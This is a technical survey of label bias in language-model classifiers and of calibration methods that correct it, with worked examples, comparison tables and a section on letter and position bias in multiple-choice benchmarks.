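Random words do not solve the problem with QNLI, where domain-context calibration lowered PaLM 2-S's accuracy to 65.6%. Zhou and colleagues give "that What old rubisco's the did Which?" as an example of a random question, and suspect that such strings form accidental connections with the examples in the prompt. Another, simpler possibility is that random words don't answer a question made of other random words, so "not entailment" is again the right answer.

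### Averaging over real inputs

Batch calibration, the method Zhou and colleagues propose instead, does without artificial inputs. It takes a batch of M real, unlabelled inputs and uses the model's average prediction on them as the estimate of the prior. In log form, the corrected score of label y for input i is:

score(y) = log p(y | xᵢ) − (1/M) Σ log p(y | xⱼ)

The sum runs over the whole batch, including input i. With two labels, this subtracts the batch's average log-odds from each input's log-odds, so an input is labeled "entailment" if its log-odds of entailment are above the batch average. Zhou and colleagues also describe the correction as dividing by the average probability, which usually gives similar results but can differ when a few scores are extreme.

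The method needs no extra runs of the model, since the software has to score the real inputs anyway. About ten inputs were enough for a good estimate. When inputs arrive over time, the software can update the average as it goes. The verdict on an input therefore depends on which other inputs the model has seen.

Across 13 datasets, with one example per class in the prompt, batch calibration raised average accuracy from 66.2% to 74.4% for PaLM 2-S and from 75.2% to 81.1% for the larger PaLM 2-L. Contextual calibration lowered PaLM 2-S's average to 62.4% but raised PaLM 2-L's to 77.8%. The table shows accuracy on QNLI (%). The PaLM 2 results come from Zhou and colleagues. The results for the other three models, whose prompts contained no examples, come from Li and colleagues.

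| Model | Uncorrected | Contextual | Domain-context | Batch | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 81.2 | 56.9 | 65.6 | 82.5 | – |
| PaLM 2-M | 78.9 | 75.6 | 63.0 | 78.9 | – |
| PaLM 2-L | 64.7 | 69.7 | 69.0 | 87.9 | – |
| Mistral 7B | 74.8 | 75.8 | 72.4 | 75.3 | 77.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 49.5 | 50.1 | 56.6 | 59.1 | 64.8 |
| Phi-3 mini | 72.7 | 71.4 | 66.2 | 74.8 | 78.5 |

Contextual calibration lowered accuracy for three of the six models and domain-context calibration for four, while batch calibration lowered it for none. Using "N/A" severely reduced accuracy only for PaLM 2-S, and for PaLM 2-L the blank pair gave a useful estimate. The gains from batch calibration were small except for PaLM 2-L and Llama 2, which had the lowest uncorrected accuracy. PaLM 2-L's jump from 64.7% to 87.9% suggests that it could already tell the two kinds of pair apart but had a large offset. With no examples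 in the prompt, batch calibration raised PaLM 2-S's accuracy on QNLI only from 49.3% to 49.6%, so the offset was not the main problem in that case.

### When one answer really is more common

Batch calibration treats the average prediction as pure bias, although the average also depends on how common each answer is among the inputs. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, point out that if a model has perfect confidence calibration, its average prediction equals the true class shares. If 10% of the messages scored 10% are violations, and every other score matches its violation rate in the same way, then the average score equals the overall share of violations, and subtracting it removes correct information.

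Suppose a filter checks 100 messages, of which 5 break the rules. It scores each of these 0.95 and each harmless message 0.05, so with a threshold of 0.5 it makes no mistakes. The average score is (5 × 0.95 + 95 × 0.05) / 100 = 0.095. Now another harmless message arrives, which is slightly suspicious and scores 0.15. Batch calibration divides by the average:

0.15 / 0.095 = 1.58 for "violation"

0.85 / 0.905 = 0.94 for "harmless"

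Dividing by their sum gives 1.58 / (1.58 + 0.94) = 0.63, so the filter flags the message. In effect, the correction has lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.095. Averaging the log-probabilities instead makes this worse. The many low scores then count for more, so the threshold falls to 0.066 and the message's score rises to 0.71.

The results of Zhou and colleagues fit this account. When they ran PaLM 2-S without examples, batch calibration noticeably lowered accuracy on four of the 13 datasets, from 85.7% to 67.9% on CB, from 69.1% to 65.0% on MRPC, from 60.2% to 56.2% on QQP and from 86.5% to 84.0% on BoolQ. All four have unequal classes. In MRPC, for example, about two thirds of the sentence pairs are paraphrases. This was a single run, and CB has only 56 test items. A large offset can matter more than the imbalance. With one example per class, PaLM 2-S scored only 45.7% on CB, and batch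 calibration raised this to 78.2%.

Zhou and colleagues also tried an adjustable version, which multiplies the average by a strength γ before subtracting it. They chose γ using 128 labelled examples per class. The largest gains over ordinary batch calibration came on CB, from 75.0% to 83.9%, and MRPC, from 68.6% to 74.3%. The labels could be hard to get for a filter. If 5% of messages are violations, someone would have to read about 2,560 random messages to find 128.

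If the true class shares are known, there is a more direct solution. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) gives the general formula:

corrected p(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) × q(y) / p(y)

Here p(y) is the model's prior and q(y) is the true share of class y. Contextual, domain-context and batch calibration all leave out q(y), which amounts to assuming that all classes are equally common. If q is 0.05 for "violation" and the batch average of 0.095 is used as the prior, the message's score falls from 0.15 to 0.08, whereas assuming equal shares would raise it to 0.63.

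It is hard to estimate q(y) without labels. *Generative Calibration* reports that two standard methods gave estimates so unstable that accuracy often fell below that of the uncorrected model. It therefore assumes equal shares as well, and lists this assumption among its main limitations.

Iqbal and colleagues had somewhat more success with one of those methods, expectation-maximisation (EM). EM starts from the model's average prediction on earlier inputs. It then repeatedly adjusts the scores of the new inputs to match the estimated class shares and re-estimates the shares from the adjusted scores. They applied it to the typed decision model Jev after changing how common each class was. Expected calibration error fell by 2.7 percentage points on financial news and 1.8 on hate speech, with no clear effect on three other datasets. Recalibrating with labelled data reduced the error much more.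 EM does not change the scores if the class shares haven't changed, so it can adjust for a rise in violations but not remove an offset that was there from the start.

The same experiments show why the average alone is hard to interpret. On CLINC150, a set of requests to a digital assistant, the average predictions of every untrained model came within 0.033 of the true class shares, on a distance scale from 0 to 1. On hate speech, they were off by 0.23 to 0.27. Subtracting the average would mostly remove correct information on CLINC150 and a good deal of real bias on hate speech, but the two cases look alike without labels.

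### Equal classes are not always enough

Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026), in *TriCalRAG*, tested contextual and batch calibration on data where the assumption of equal classes was true. Two open models judged whether short excerpts from computer logs showed an anomaly, and exactly half of the excerpts did. Patel and colleagues counted a combination of model, dataset and prompt as degenerate if the model called fewer than 15% or more than 85% of the excerpts anomalous. Of 24 combinations, 11 were degenerate without correction, 10 with contextual calibration and 12 with batch calibration.

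Batch calibration did surprisingly little, given that it compares each input with the average. A few extreme scores may be the reason. If 10 of 100 excerpts score 0.9 and the rest score 0.001, the average is 0.091, and dividing by it still leaves only 10 excerpts above the threshold. Averaging log-probabilities might not help either, because the average log-odds can also fall in the gap between two clusters of unequal size.

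Changing the prompt worked better. When Patel and colleagues added the three most similar past incidents, with their correct labels, to each prompt, none of the eight set-ups was degenerate. Contextual calibration then made two of them degenerate. The examples in such prompts differ from item to item, so the offset probably does too. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that measuring the prior separately for every item would solve this but can take too much computation to be practical.

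### Letting the model write the inputs

Batch calibration needs real inputs, which a developer may not have before deploying a classifier. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Generation*, propose synthetic data calibration, in which the model writes its own inputs. The prompt lists a few worked examples, each with its input and label, and stops where the next input should begin, so the model continues with a new one. Wang and Liu generated 40 of these inputs per task, had the model classify them, and divided its predictions on real inputs by its average prediction on the generated ones.

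On more than 270 tasks, this raised Llama 3's micro-F1, a score close to accuracy, from 0.562 to 0.663. Contextual calibration reached 0.581 and domain-context calibration 0.610. For Qwen2-7B, the score rose from 0.579 to 0.667. Wang and Liu also measured Llama 3's label bias, which was 0.098 without correction, 0.060 with random words, 0.041 with synthetic inputs and 0.029 with the average over real inputs. Synthetic inputs therefore gave most of the benefit of real ones, and five of them were enough to match random words.

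The method still assumes equal classes, and it adds another problem because the examples in the prompt influence what the model writes. *Generative Calibration*, which used the same idea two years earlier, illustrates the procedure with a prompt containing two positive film reviews. The four generated texts it shows are all favourable, including "unexpected and absolutely amazing", and the average prediction is 96% positive. An unbiased classifier would give a similar average, because the texts are positive. Dividing by 0.96 is justified only if the model favours "positive" to the same degree when it classifies real reviews.

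Wang and Liu also warn that the generated inputs may not resemble real ones in specialised fields, and that their quality depends on the prompt and the choice of examples. A guard model may be a difficult case for both reasons, since it would have to write realistic unsafe messages.

### Choosing an estimator

| Method | What it needs | Extra runs of the model | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | One or a few blank inputs | 1 to 3 per prompt | The blank input has a right answer, or the task's vocabulary causes the bias |
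| Domain-context calibration | About 50 unlabelled texts | About 20 per prompt | The task depends on how two texts relate, or the random words are evidence for one class |
| Batch calibration | About 10 or more real inputs | None | Classes are unequal, or a few extreme scores dominate the average |
| Synthetic data calibration | A few labelled examples and a model that can write inputs | About 40 inputs to write and classify | Classes are unequal, or the generated inputs differ from real ones |
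| Task calibration | Inputs that consist of two parts | 2 per item | One part alone already points to the right answer |

Batch calibration is the safest of these choices for a task like QNLI, which has two texts and balanced classes. For a filter for rare violations, using labelled messages to set a threshold on the uncorrected scores would be safer than applying a correction that assumes half of all messages are violations.

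## An audit of 279 classification tasks before and after correction

*Beyond Performance* (Reif and Schwartz, 2024) measured bias before and after correction, whereas most studies of contextual calibration and its successors judged a correction by how much it raised accuracy or F1. Reif and Schwartz tested models on 264,176 items from 279 tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of language tasks with written instructions. The tasks include sentiment analysis, toxic language detection and textual entailment, and the most common labels are "yes" and "no".

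Reif and Schwartz tested five models from 2023: Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, and Falcon with 7 and 40 billion. They tested each as a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and in an instruction-tuned version, for a total of ten models. Their prompts contained 0 to 16 worked examples.

### Why accuracy is a poor measure of bias

Suppose that two filters each check 100 safe and 100 unsafe messages, with these invented results:

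| Filter | Safe, called "safe" | Safe, called "unsafe" | Unsafe, called "safe" | Unsafe, called "unsafe" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 25 | 25 | 75 | 75% |
| B | 98 | 2 | 48 | 52 | 75% |

Both filters are right 75% of the time, but B answers "safe" 146 times out of 200 and lets through almost half of the unsafe messages. A correction that turned B into A would remove the bias without improving accuracy. A correction can also increase both accuracy and bias. If it turned a filter that was right on 60% of each kind of message into B, accuracy would rise by 15 points and the filter would become strongly biased toward "safe".

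Lin, Wang and You (2025) report in *Ensemble Debiasing Across Class and Sample Levels for Fairer Prompting Accuracy* that Llama 2 13B had 88% accuracy on DBPedia overall, but only 28% on the category "Nature". DBPedia has fourteen equally common categories, so even failing completely on one lowers overall accuracy by only 7 points.

### Two measures of label bias

Reif and Schwartz's first measure compares outcomes across classes. It is the relative standard deviation of class accuracy, or RSD:

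RSD = √[ (1/K) Σ (acc_k − acc)² ] / acc

K is the number of labels, acc_k is the model's accuracy on items whose correct label is k, and acc is its overall accuracy. Filter A has an RSD of 0. Filter B's class accuracies, 0.98 and 0.52, are each 0.23 away from its overall accuracy of 0.75, so its RSD is 0.23/0.75 = 0.31. A model that always gives the same answer has an RSD of 1 when there are two equally common labels and 1.73 when there are four.

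The second measure, BiasScore, uses probabilities. For each task, Reif and Schwartz set aside 32 labelled texts. They averaged the model's probabilities over the texts of each class, then averaged these class averages to get p̄(y), so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. BiasScore is the distance between p̄ and an even split:

BiasScore = ½ Σ |p̄(y) − 1/K|

If p̄ is 0.70 for "safe" and 0.30 for "unsafe", BiasScore is 0.20. Unequal class sizes don't distort BiasScore the way they distort batch calibration, but computing it requires labeled examples.

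The two measures can disagree. A filter that gives every message a 55% probability of being safe has a BiasScore of only 0.05, but it never answers "unsafe", so its RSD is 1. Another filter might give safe messages a 99% probability of being safe and unsafe messages a 45% probability. It makes no mistakes, so its RSD is 0. But its BiasScore is 0.22, and slightly harder unsafe messages would get past it.

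Neither measure isolates the offset. RSD is also high when one class is harder to recognise. BiasScore is noisy because it is calculated from 32 texts. With two labels, an unbiased model that is right 80% of the time and nearly certain of every answer would still have a BiasScore of about 0.06 on average.

### Bias before correction

With zero or two examples, every model had an RSD of at least 0.6, and the base models' RSD was around 0.9. BiasScore reached 0.25 without examples. Eight examples reduced both measures, and sixteen reduced them only slightly further. The table shows averages over all tasks with eight examples, for the six models with exact figures. F1 is on a scale from 0 to 1.

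| Model | F1 | RSD | BiasScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 0.470 | 0.690 | 0.077 |
| Llama 2 7B, tuned | 0.571 | 0.417 | 0.141 |
| Llama 2 13B, base | 0.540 | 0.546 | 0.088 |
| Llama 2 13B, tuned | 0.592 | 0.397 | 0.134 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.601 | 0.432 | 0.064 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 0.607 | 0.389 | 0.085 |

Even the lowest RSD, 0.389, is large. On a task with two equally common labels, a model with 98% accuracy on one label and 42% on the other would have an RSD of 0.4.

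Instruction tuning lowered RSD in all three pairs but raised BiasScore. Reif and Schwartz conclude that tuned models become more confident about some classes than others, and that a subtler bias remains. Noise may explain part of the increase in BiasScore, because the average of 32 probabilities varies more when each is close to 0 or 1. The tuned Llama 2 models may also have had an advantage, since they were trained on some data from the same collection of tasks. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters lowered RSD substantially for the base model and slightly for the tuned one.

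The choice of examples mattered more than model size. Reif and Schwartz gave the base Llama 2 7B model five different sets of eight examples per task. With the best set for each task, its F1 was 0.565 and its RSD was 0.384, compared with 0.355 and 1.083 with the worst set. Across tasks and sets, F1 and RSD had a correlation of −0.74, partly because the formula for RSD divides by accuracy.

On 197 tasks with two labels, average bias hardly changed until seven or all eight examples had the same label. Individual prompts may still have shifted considerably, because Reif and Schwartz averaged the size of the bias over prompts skewed in both directions. If a model already has an offset of +1, and skewed examples shift it by +0.5 in one prompt and −0.5 in another, the offsets become 1.5 and 0.5, and their average size is still 1. The average rises only when the shift is larger than the existing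 offset. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict the majority label bias in GPT-3 and the Llama 3.1 judge.

### What remained after correction

Reif and Schwartz tested contextual calibration, domain-context calibration (which replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's texts) and LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. They fine-tuned only Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, with five passes through 16 labelled examples per task.

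Contextual calibration did so poorly on tuned models that they looked for more natural inputs. Blank texts and random words, they suspected, are unlike anything a model sees during instruction tuning. Their own method, leave-one-out calibration, uses the worked examples already in the prompt:

1. Remove one example from the prompt and have the model classify its text using the others. Otherwise the model could copy the answer.
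2. Repeat this for every example.
3. Average the probabilities within each class, then average the class averages.
4. Divide the model's probabilities on new inputs by the result, as in contextual calibration.

The third step matters when the examples are unbalanced. Suppose the model gives "positive" an average probability of 85% on three positive reviews and 45% on the only negative one. The average over all four reviews is 75%, while the average of the two class averages is 65%. The method uses the second figure, so it moves the threshold for "positive" from 50% to 65%.

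Reif and Schwartz show the effects of the four methods as graphs, without exact figures:

| Correction | F1 | RSD | BiasScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | Little or no gain, sometimes a loss | Worse for tuned models, sometimes for base models | Worse for tuned models, sometimes for base models |
| Domain-context calibration | Large gains with few or no examples | Often better, but little help for tuned models with 8 or more examples | Often better, with the same exception |
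| LoRA fine-tuning | Large gains throughout | Better throughout, but still fairly high | Worse |
| Leave-one-out calibration, 8 or 16 examples | Close to LoRA | Better than LoRA, but still considerable | Lowest |

Leave-one-out calibration takes far less computation than fine-tuning, but it needs examples. With four, it was often about as good as the next best calibration method.

Fitting a correction to labelled data also leaves some differences between classes. Lin and colleagues used labelled texts to search for the adjustment to each class's probability that best reduced both errors and gaps in accuracy between classes. With one example in the prompt, this raised Llama 2 13B's average accuracy on seven datasets from 59.4% to 72.2% and reduced the average accuracy gap between pairs of classes from 40.5 to 15.0 points.

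### Newer models

No study appears to have repeated the audit on newer models at the same scale. The closest is by Bhatt and Ivanova, who tested twelve open models from the Falcon 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families on ten datasets with equally common classes. They simplified BiasScore by replacing average probabilities with the share of verdicts each label received. Larger models were usually less biased. Most of the bias was on yes/no questions, where the models tended to answer "No", and on entailment questions with three possible answers, where Llama 3.1 8B never gave the answer that stood for "contradiction".

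Bhatt and Ivanova also propose a correction, RBCorr, which subtracts each label's average log-probability over 100 labelled texts, split equally among the classes. The table shows the bias of Llama 3.1 8B before and after three corrections, averaged over the datasets of each type.

| Questions | Version | Uncorrected | Contextual | Batch | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no (4 datasets) | Base | 0.276 | 0.105 | 0.079 | 0.012 |
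| Yes/no (4 datasets) | Tuned | 0.112 | 0.062 | 0.051 | 0.012 |
| Entailment (2 datasets) | Base | 0.332 | 0.318 | 0.191 | 0.114 |
| Entailment (2 datasets) | Tuned | 0.263 | 0.207 | 0.184 | 0.109 |
| Exams, A to D (4 datasets) | Base | 0.098 | 0.444 | 0.105 | 0.063 |
| Exams, A to D (4 datasets) | Tuned | 0.050 | 0.136 | 0.030 | 0.042 |

Contextual calibration cut the base model's bias by more than half on yes/no questions but more than quadrupled it on exam questions. RBCorr did best in five of the six rows. Like leave-one-out calibration, it uses ordinary inputs and gives each class equal weight.

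Cho and Inoue (2025), in *StaICC*, found a similar pattern for accuracy on ten datasets where the model classifies a single text. They report average accuracy with each correction for ten models, the newest from the Llama 3 and Qwen2 families. Contextual calibration lowered accuracy for all ten models, by 0.5 to 9.0 points. Domain-context calibration raised it for four models and batch calibration for eight. Two identical blank texts may explain the failure on QNLI, but they can't explain the drops here because each input has only one text.

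Two studies from 2026 measured bias in more recent models on narrower tasks. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models, most of them open, yes/no questions such as whether someone who is "probably" going to a party "might" be there. They scored each model by its accuracy on questions where "Yes" is correct or on questions where "No" is correct, whichever was lower, so a model that always answers "Yes" scores 0. Only nine models beat chance, and most had a fixed preference for one answer. The researchers did not test any correction, though they expect that calibration could often remove these preferences.

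Guo and Yuan tried twenty pairs of label words, with eight examples in alternating order. Llama 3 8B gave one label to at least 80% of inputs for 13 of the 18 pairs that could be scored, and Qwen3.5 9B did so for 7 of 20. Only the pair "strong" and "weak" worked well for all five models. With "safe" and "unsafe" as labels, Qwen3.5 answered "unsafe" at least 97% of the time on a balanced set, however the researchers arranged the examples. This was a base model, so the result does not directly apply to models tuned as filters.

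### Labels of several tokens

The corrections described so far work best when every label is a single token. The probability of a longer label is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. Every extra token multiplies the product by a number below one, so short labels have an advantage regardless of the text being classified. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call this label length bias. When Llama 3.1 8B sorted Yahoo questions by topic, it chose short labels such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often.

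The usual remedy is length normalisation, which replaces the product with the geometric mean, the nth root for a label of n tokens:

P_norm(y | x) = P(y | x)^(1/n)

This tends to favour labels with predictable endings. Once the model has written "Business &", the next word is almost certain to be "Finance", and that near-certainty raises the label's average even when the text is about something else. Normalised contextual calibration therefore adds a second step. It divides by the same quantity measured on content-free inputs:

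score(y) = P_norm(y | x) / P_norm(y | content-free)

Suppose that "Sports" is one token and "Business & Finance" is three. On a blank input, an invented model gives "Sports" a probability of 0.10. It gives the other label's tokens 0.02, 0.40 and 0.80, which multiply to 0.0064 and have a geometric mean of 0.186. The model then reads two articles:

- For a match report, "Sports" gets 0.30 and the three tokens get 0.04, 0.80 and 0.96, with a product of 0.031.
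- For an article about the sale of a football club, which belongs under business, "Sports" gets 0.12 and the three tokens get 0.12, 0.80 and 0.96, with a product of 0.092.

Each cell below gives the score of "Sports", then that of "Business & Finance", and the verdict.

| Method | Match report | Sale of a club |
|---|---|---|
| Product of probabilities | 0.30, 0.031: Sports | 0.12, 0.092: Sports (wrong) |
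| Length normalisation | 0.30, 0.313: Business (wrong) | 0.12, 0.452: Business |
| Contextual calibration of whole labels | 3.0, 4.8: Business (wrong) | 1.2, 14.4: Business |
| Normalised contextual calibration | 3.0, 1.7: Sports | 1.2, 2.4: Business |

Contextual calibration fails on the match report because each of the long label's three tokens is somewhat more likely after a real text than after a blank one, and together these increases make the label 4.8 times as likely. Normalised contextual calibration takes the cube root of this ratio, which is the same as dividing its logarithm, the PMI score, by the number of tokens.

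This could still put long labels at a disadvantage. For example, a three-token label scores 2 if the text makes its first token eight times as likely and the other two were already nearly certain, while a one-token label with the same evidence scores 8. In the experiments, however, the predicted labels were close in length to the correct ones.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also tried an absurd label to show why length normalisation and contextual calibration are both necessary. They added the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* to five ordinary sentiment labels and gave Llama 3.1 8B an enthusiastic product review. The model chose the passage with 41% under length normalisation alone and with 99% under contextual calibration alone. With both steps, it chose "very positive" with 81%.

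They tested the method on eight datasets with between 4 and 150 classes: AG News, SST-5, Yahoo, DBPedia, 20 Newsgroups, TREC-50, Banking77 and CLINC150. The table shows average macro-F1 out of 100.

| Model | Product, 5 examples | Contextual, 5 examples | Normalised contextual, 5 examples | Product, no examples | Normalised contextual, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 38.7 | 12.9 | 49.9 | 28.1 | 42.4 |
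| Mistral 7B | 49.7 | 14.6 | 60.3 | 26.0 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.7 | 15.6 | 58.7 | 30.2 | 44.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.2 | 15.4 | 63.5 | 30.6 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.5 | 24.1 | 64.5 | 32.0 | 47.6 |

Compared with the second-best method for each model, the average gain was 6.9 to 8.8 points with five examples and 6.3 to 10.7 without any. Gains on single datasets could be much larger. On 20 Newsgroups, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 43.3 with length normalisation alone to 67.7. But the method barely improved confidence calibration, with an expected calibration error of 0.133, against 0.135 with length normalisation alone.

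The other corrections also score poorly on whole labels without length normalisation. On Llama 3.1 8B with five examples, domain-context calibration averaged 17.7 and batch calibration 22.2, both far below the uncorrected 54.2. With length normalisation, they scored 65.6 and 65.9, slightly better than normalised contextual calibration at 63.5. Reif and Schwartz normalised for length in their audit, so a lack of normalisation does not explain the poor results of contextual calibration there.

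On two datasets with few classes, normalised contextual calibration lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score, from 83.8 to 78.0 on AG News and from 42.3 to 38.2 on SST-5. The length-normalised form of batch calibration matched the uncalibrated score on AG News and raised the SST-5 score to 49.5. The losses are therefore more likely due to the blank inputs used in contextual calibration than to calibration itself. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give a different explanation, that calibration is unnecessary here because five examples already show the model nearly all the labels.

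## Multiple-choice exams answered with A, B, C or D

Developers often compare language models by their scores on multiple-choice exams. One of the most widely used is MMLU, a set of 14,042 four-option questions on 57 subjects. The prompt lists the options as A to D, and the software usually takes the letter with the highest first-token probability as the answer. The letters are the labels here, but unlike "safe" or "positive", "A" stands for something different in every question, so a lean toward A can't reflect knowledge of the subject.

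A bias toward one letter can change a model's score. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions and picks A for all the others. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters, it scores 70%, because a quarter of its guesses are right. It would score 100% if every correct answer were A, and 60% if every correct answer were D.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, ran this test by moving every correct answer in MMLU to the same letter. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, a study of model leaderboards, did the same with eleven models. The table shows accuracy (%) from Zheng and colleagues in the first three rows and from Alzahrani and colleagues in the other three.

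| Model | Original order | All under A | All under B | All under C | All under D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |
| Falcon 40B, tuned | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, base | 41.8 | 66.4 | 30.4 | 36.3 | 23.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, tuned | 46.4 | 30.8 | 69.4 | 50.1 | 28.2 |
| Yi 34B | 73.4 | 66.2 | 75.2 | 78.1 | 73.9 |

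Llama 30B scores 14 points below GPT-3.5 Turbo when the answers are in their original order, but 3 points above it when every correct answer is under A. The favoured letter differs between models, and even between the base and tuned versions of Llama 2 7B. Alzahrani and colleagues found that small changes of this kind could move a model by up to eight places in a ranking of eleven models.

Zheng and colleagues measure a model's preference for certain letters with RStd. They group the questions by correct letter, calculate the model's accuracy on each group, and take the standard deviation of the four accuracies. RStd is in percentage points because, unlike the RSD that Reif and Schwartz used in their audit, it is not divided by overall accuracy.

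### The letter or the place in the list

In an ordinary exam, B is always the second option. A model that picks B too often may have a token bias toward the letter or a position bias toward the second place. Reordering the option texts cannot separate the two, because B is still the second option. Zheng and colleagues tried to separate them in two experiments and concluded that the letter was the main cause.

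One experiment removed the letters and listed the bare options. GPT-3.5 Turbo then had to write out the text of its choice, and its RStd on MMLU fell from 5.5 to 1.0. The average drop across 20 models was 6.4 points. The options stayed in the same places, so removing the letters should not have reduced a pure position bias. Some models apparently did have a position bias, since RStd fell only from 8.5 to 7.0 for Llama 30B and rose from 7.5 to 9.6 for Llama 2 13B.

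Removing the letters also changes the readout. For the open models, the software had to compare the length-adjusted probabilities of whole option texts, so the lean might have shrunk because of the new scoring method. Alzahrani and colleagues kept the letters in the prompt but scored the option texts instead. RStd fell for nine of their eleven models, for example from 12.0 to 5.1 for Llama 2 13B, although the prompt was identical. Much of the lean therefore seems to arise when the model has to produce a letter, which is consistent with token bias. However, accuracy also fell by 4 to 17 points, and a readout that makes less use of the listed options may also be less sensitive to their positions.

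In their other experiment, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters into orders such as B, D, A, C, so that each letter appeared in every place during the exam. RStd should then fall to nearly zero if only the place matters, and stay the same if only the letter does. For GPT-3.5 Turbo it went from 5.5 to 5.1, which suggests that the bias comes mainly from the letter.

When Alzahrani and colleagues repeated this test, the change in RStd ranged from −9.0 to +15.2 points, and they called the results inconclusive. RStd fell from 11.0 to 1.9 for the tuned Llama 2 70B, as expected from a position bias. It rose from 8.5 to 23.7 for the base Llama 2 7B, which neither explanation predicts on its own. Perhaps that model's two biases had partly cancelled out in the normal order. All eleven models also lost accuracy, so the strange layout must have had effects of its own.

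Alzahrani and colleagues then replaced A to D with four rare symbols that have no familiar order, such as "§" and "ü". RStd rose for ten of the eleven models and stayed the same for the other, and accuracy fell for all of them. The RStd of the small model phi-2 rose from 4.0 to 39.1. The change should have reduced any lean that came from the letter A or the alphabet, so models can evidently lean toward arbitrary symbols too.

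When Alzahrani and colleagues shuffled which rare symbol labelled which position, RStd fell for most of the eleven models but usually remained substantial. That would fit a mixture of symbol bias and position bias, but they say they could not work out how much each contributed. The test also covered only three subjects with 100 questions each, so each symbol marked the correct answer to only about 25 questions per subject. With so few, chance alone would produce an RStd of 7 or 8 points.

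The experiments give good evidence that the option letters affect the answers of most of these models, but they do not show that the options' positions have little effect. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, still describes the question of letters versus positions as disputed. The answer affects which remedies can work, because replacing the letters with new symbols could remove only a preference for the old letters. A similar problem arises with the names of the options in typed decision models.

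In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025) tested 97 models on exam questions for Chilean teachers. For some of the models, they moved the correct answer to each of the four places in turn, and several did worse when it was D. The researchers note that their design can't show whether these models avoid the letter D or the last place. Their result agrees with Zheng and colleagues' finding that the favoured letter varied, although they present it as contrary to a preference for A in the earlier work. The bias hardly affected the benchmark's scores, because the correct answers were already spread almost evenly over the letters.

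Exams written by models may not have this protection. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports that nearly all the models tested made D the correct answer too rarely when they wrote questions. A model that avoids answering D would score higher on such an exam than it should. When the models wrote options without letters, they put the correct answer first more often, so the letters seem to have limited a position bias in this task.

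### PriDe, step by step

Zheng and colleagues also proposed a correction called PriDe, short for debiasing with prior estimation. It removes the combined lean toward a letter and its usual place, so it works without knowing which of them is responsible. PriDe assumes that the probability of each letter is the product of two factors, rescaled to sum to one:

P(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × preference(option text under that letter)

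A model's answer depends on both its prior, the tendency to choose a particular letter regardless of the option under it, and its preference, which is how strongly it favors each option's text regardless of the letter. A single run shows only the product of the two, but rotating the options among the letters makes it possible to separate them.

Take an invented question about the capital of Australia, with three options. The model's preferences for Canberra, Sydney and Perth are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1, and its prior favours A over B and C by 2 : 1 : 1. With Canberra under A, the products are 6, 2 and 1, so A gets 6/9, or 0.667. The three rotations give:

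| Options in order A, B, C | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra, Sydney, Perth | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.111 | Canberra |
| Perth, Canberra, Sydney | 0.286 | 0.429 | 0.286 | Canberra |
| Sydney, Perth, Canberra | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.375 | Sydney |

To recover the prior, PriDe takes the geometric mean of each column. For A, this is the cube root of 0.667 × 0.286 × 0.500, or 0.457. For B and C it is 0.228. Dividing by the sum gives 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, which is the 2 : 1 : 1 prior. This works because each city has stood once under each letter, so the preferences multiply every column by the same amount and cancel out. In general, with n rotations:

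prior(letter) = softmax[ (1/n) Σ log P(letter | rotation) ]

PriDe does this for a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and averages the resulting priors. For these questions, it chooses the option text with the highest average probability over the rotations, which in the example is Canberra with 49%. It runs every other question only once and divides the letter probabilities by the average prior. If a new question gets 0.45 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.20 for C, dividing by the average prior of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 gives 0.90, 1.40 and 0.80. After rescaling, these become 29%, 45% and 26%, so the answer changes from A to B. This is equivalent to subtracting ln 2, or 0.69, from the log-odds of A against B.

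PriDe estimates the prior without using the correct answers. An uneven spread of correct answers across the letters would distort batch calibration's estimate, but it doesn't affect PriDe's, because the rotations put each correct answer under every letter once. PriDe also avoids the blank inputs that made contextual calibration lower Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on exam questions.

PriDe's main attraction is that it needs little extra computation. With four options, it runs 5% of the questions four times and the rest once, an average of 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 = 1.15 runs per question. All of MMLU therefore takes about 16,150 runs, compared with 56,168 for rotating the options in every question and 337,008 for averaging over all 24 possible orders.

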